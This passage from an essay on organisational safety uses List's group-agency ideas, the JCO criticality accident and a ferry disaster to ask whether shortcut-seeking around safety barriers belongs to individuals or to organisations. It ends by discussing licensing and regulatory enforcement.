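One of List's examples, about a court, shows how a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. The same thing can happen in a safety review. Suppose three reviewers vote separately on whether a rocket's seals, software and fuel tank are safe, and each believes a different part is dangerous. Every part passes by two votes to one, so the chair concludes that the rocket is ready, although all three reviewers would refuse to launch it. Nobody has hidden anything or given in to pressure. The chair could prevent this by also asking each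 reviewer for an overall verdict.

But List's conditions are too easily met to settle the question about containment. Even a thermostat meets them, and it doesn't look for ways round a barrier. A better test is whether the organization finds a new route when someone closes the old one, regardless of who works there. JCO comes fairly close to passing, given its series of changes and its silence towards the regulator. The ferry company, which a commentator on the official inquiry called "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, does not, because looking for shortcuts takes some attention and a sloppy organization fails to look at what is happening.

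The answer affects what would prevent the next accident. If the search for shortcuts belongs to individuals, the main remedies should be training, supervision and better-designed machines. If it belongs to the organization, new employees will face the same targets and probably find similar shortcuts, as happened at NASA between the two shuttle losses. In that case, the targets have to change, along with the power to switch off barriers. Both kinds of change are worth making, because an organization can act only through its members, and List does not excuse those members. Managers may be responsible for carrying out a decision, directors and even regulators for authorizing it, and founders for designing an organization that was likely to make it.

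Arbital points to an advantage regulators have over companies but would not have over Omohundro's robot. The law can punish the people who make a company's decisions, so a director may refuse a profitable shortcut for fear of a trial. This works only if somebody can identify the director responsible. After the ferry disaster, the law found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match nearly 200 deaths. List therefore suggests that powerful organizations in high-stakes work should be licensed to operate only if they can show they have procedures for judging their own conduct and acting on that judgement.

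A licence of this kind would be a barrier beyond the control of the people on shift, and the arithmetic shows that there should be at least one such barrier. But the licence has to be enforced. JCO already had a licence with a mass limit, which it kept until early 2000, months after the accident. The regulator had visited the plant only twice a year, and never while it was running.
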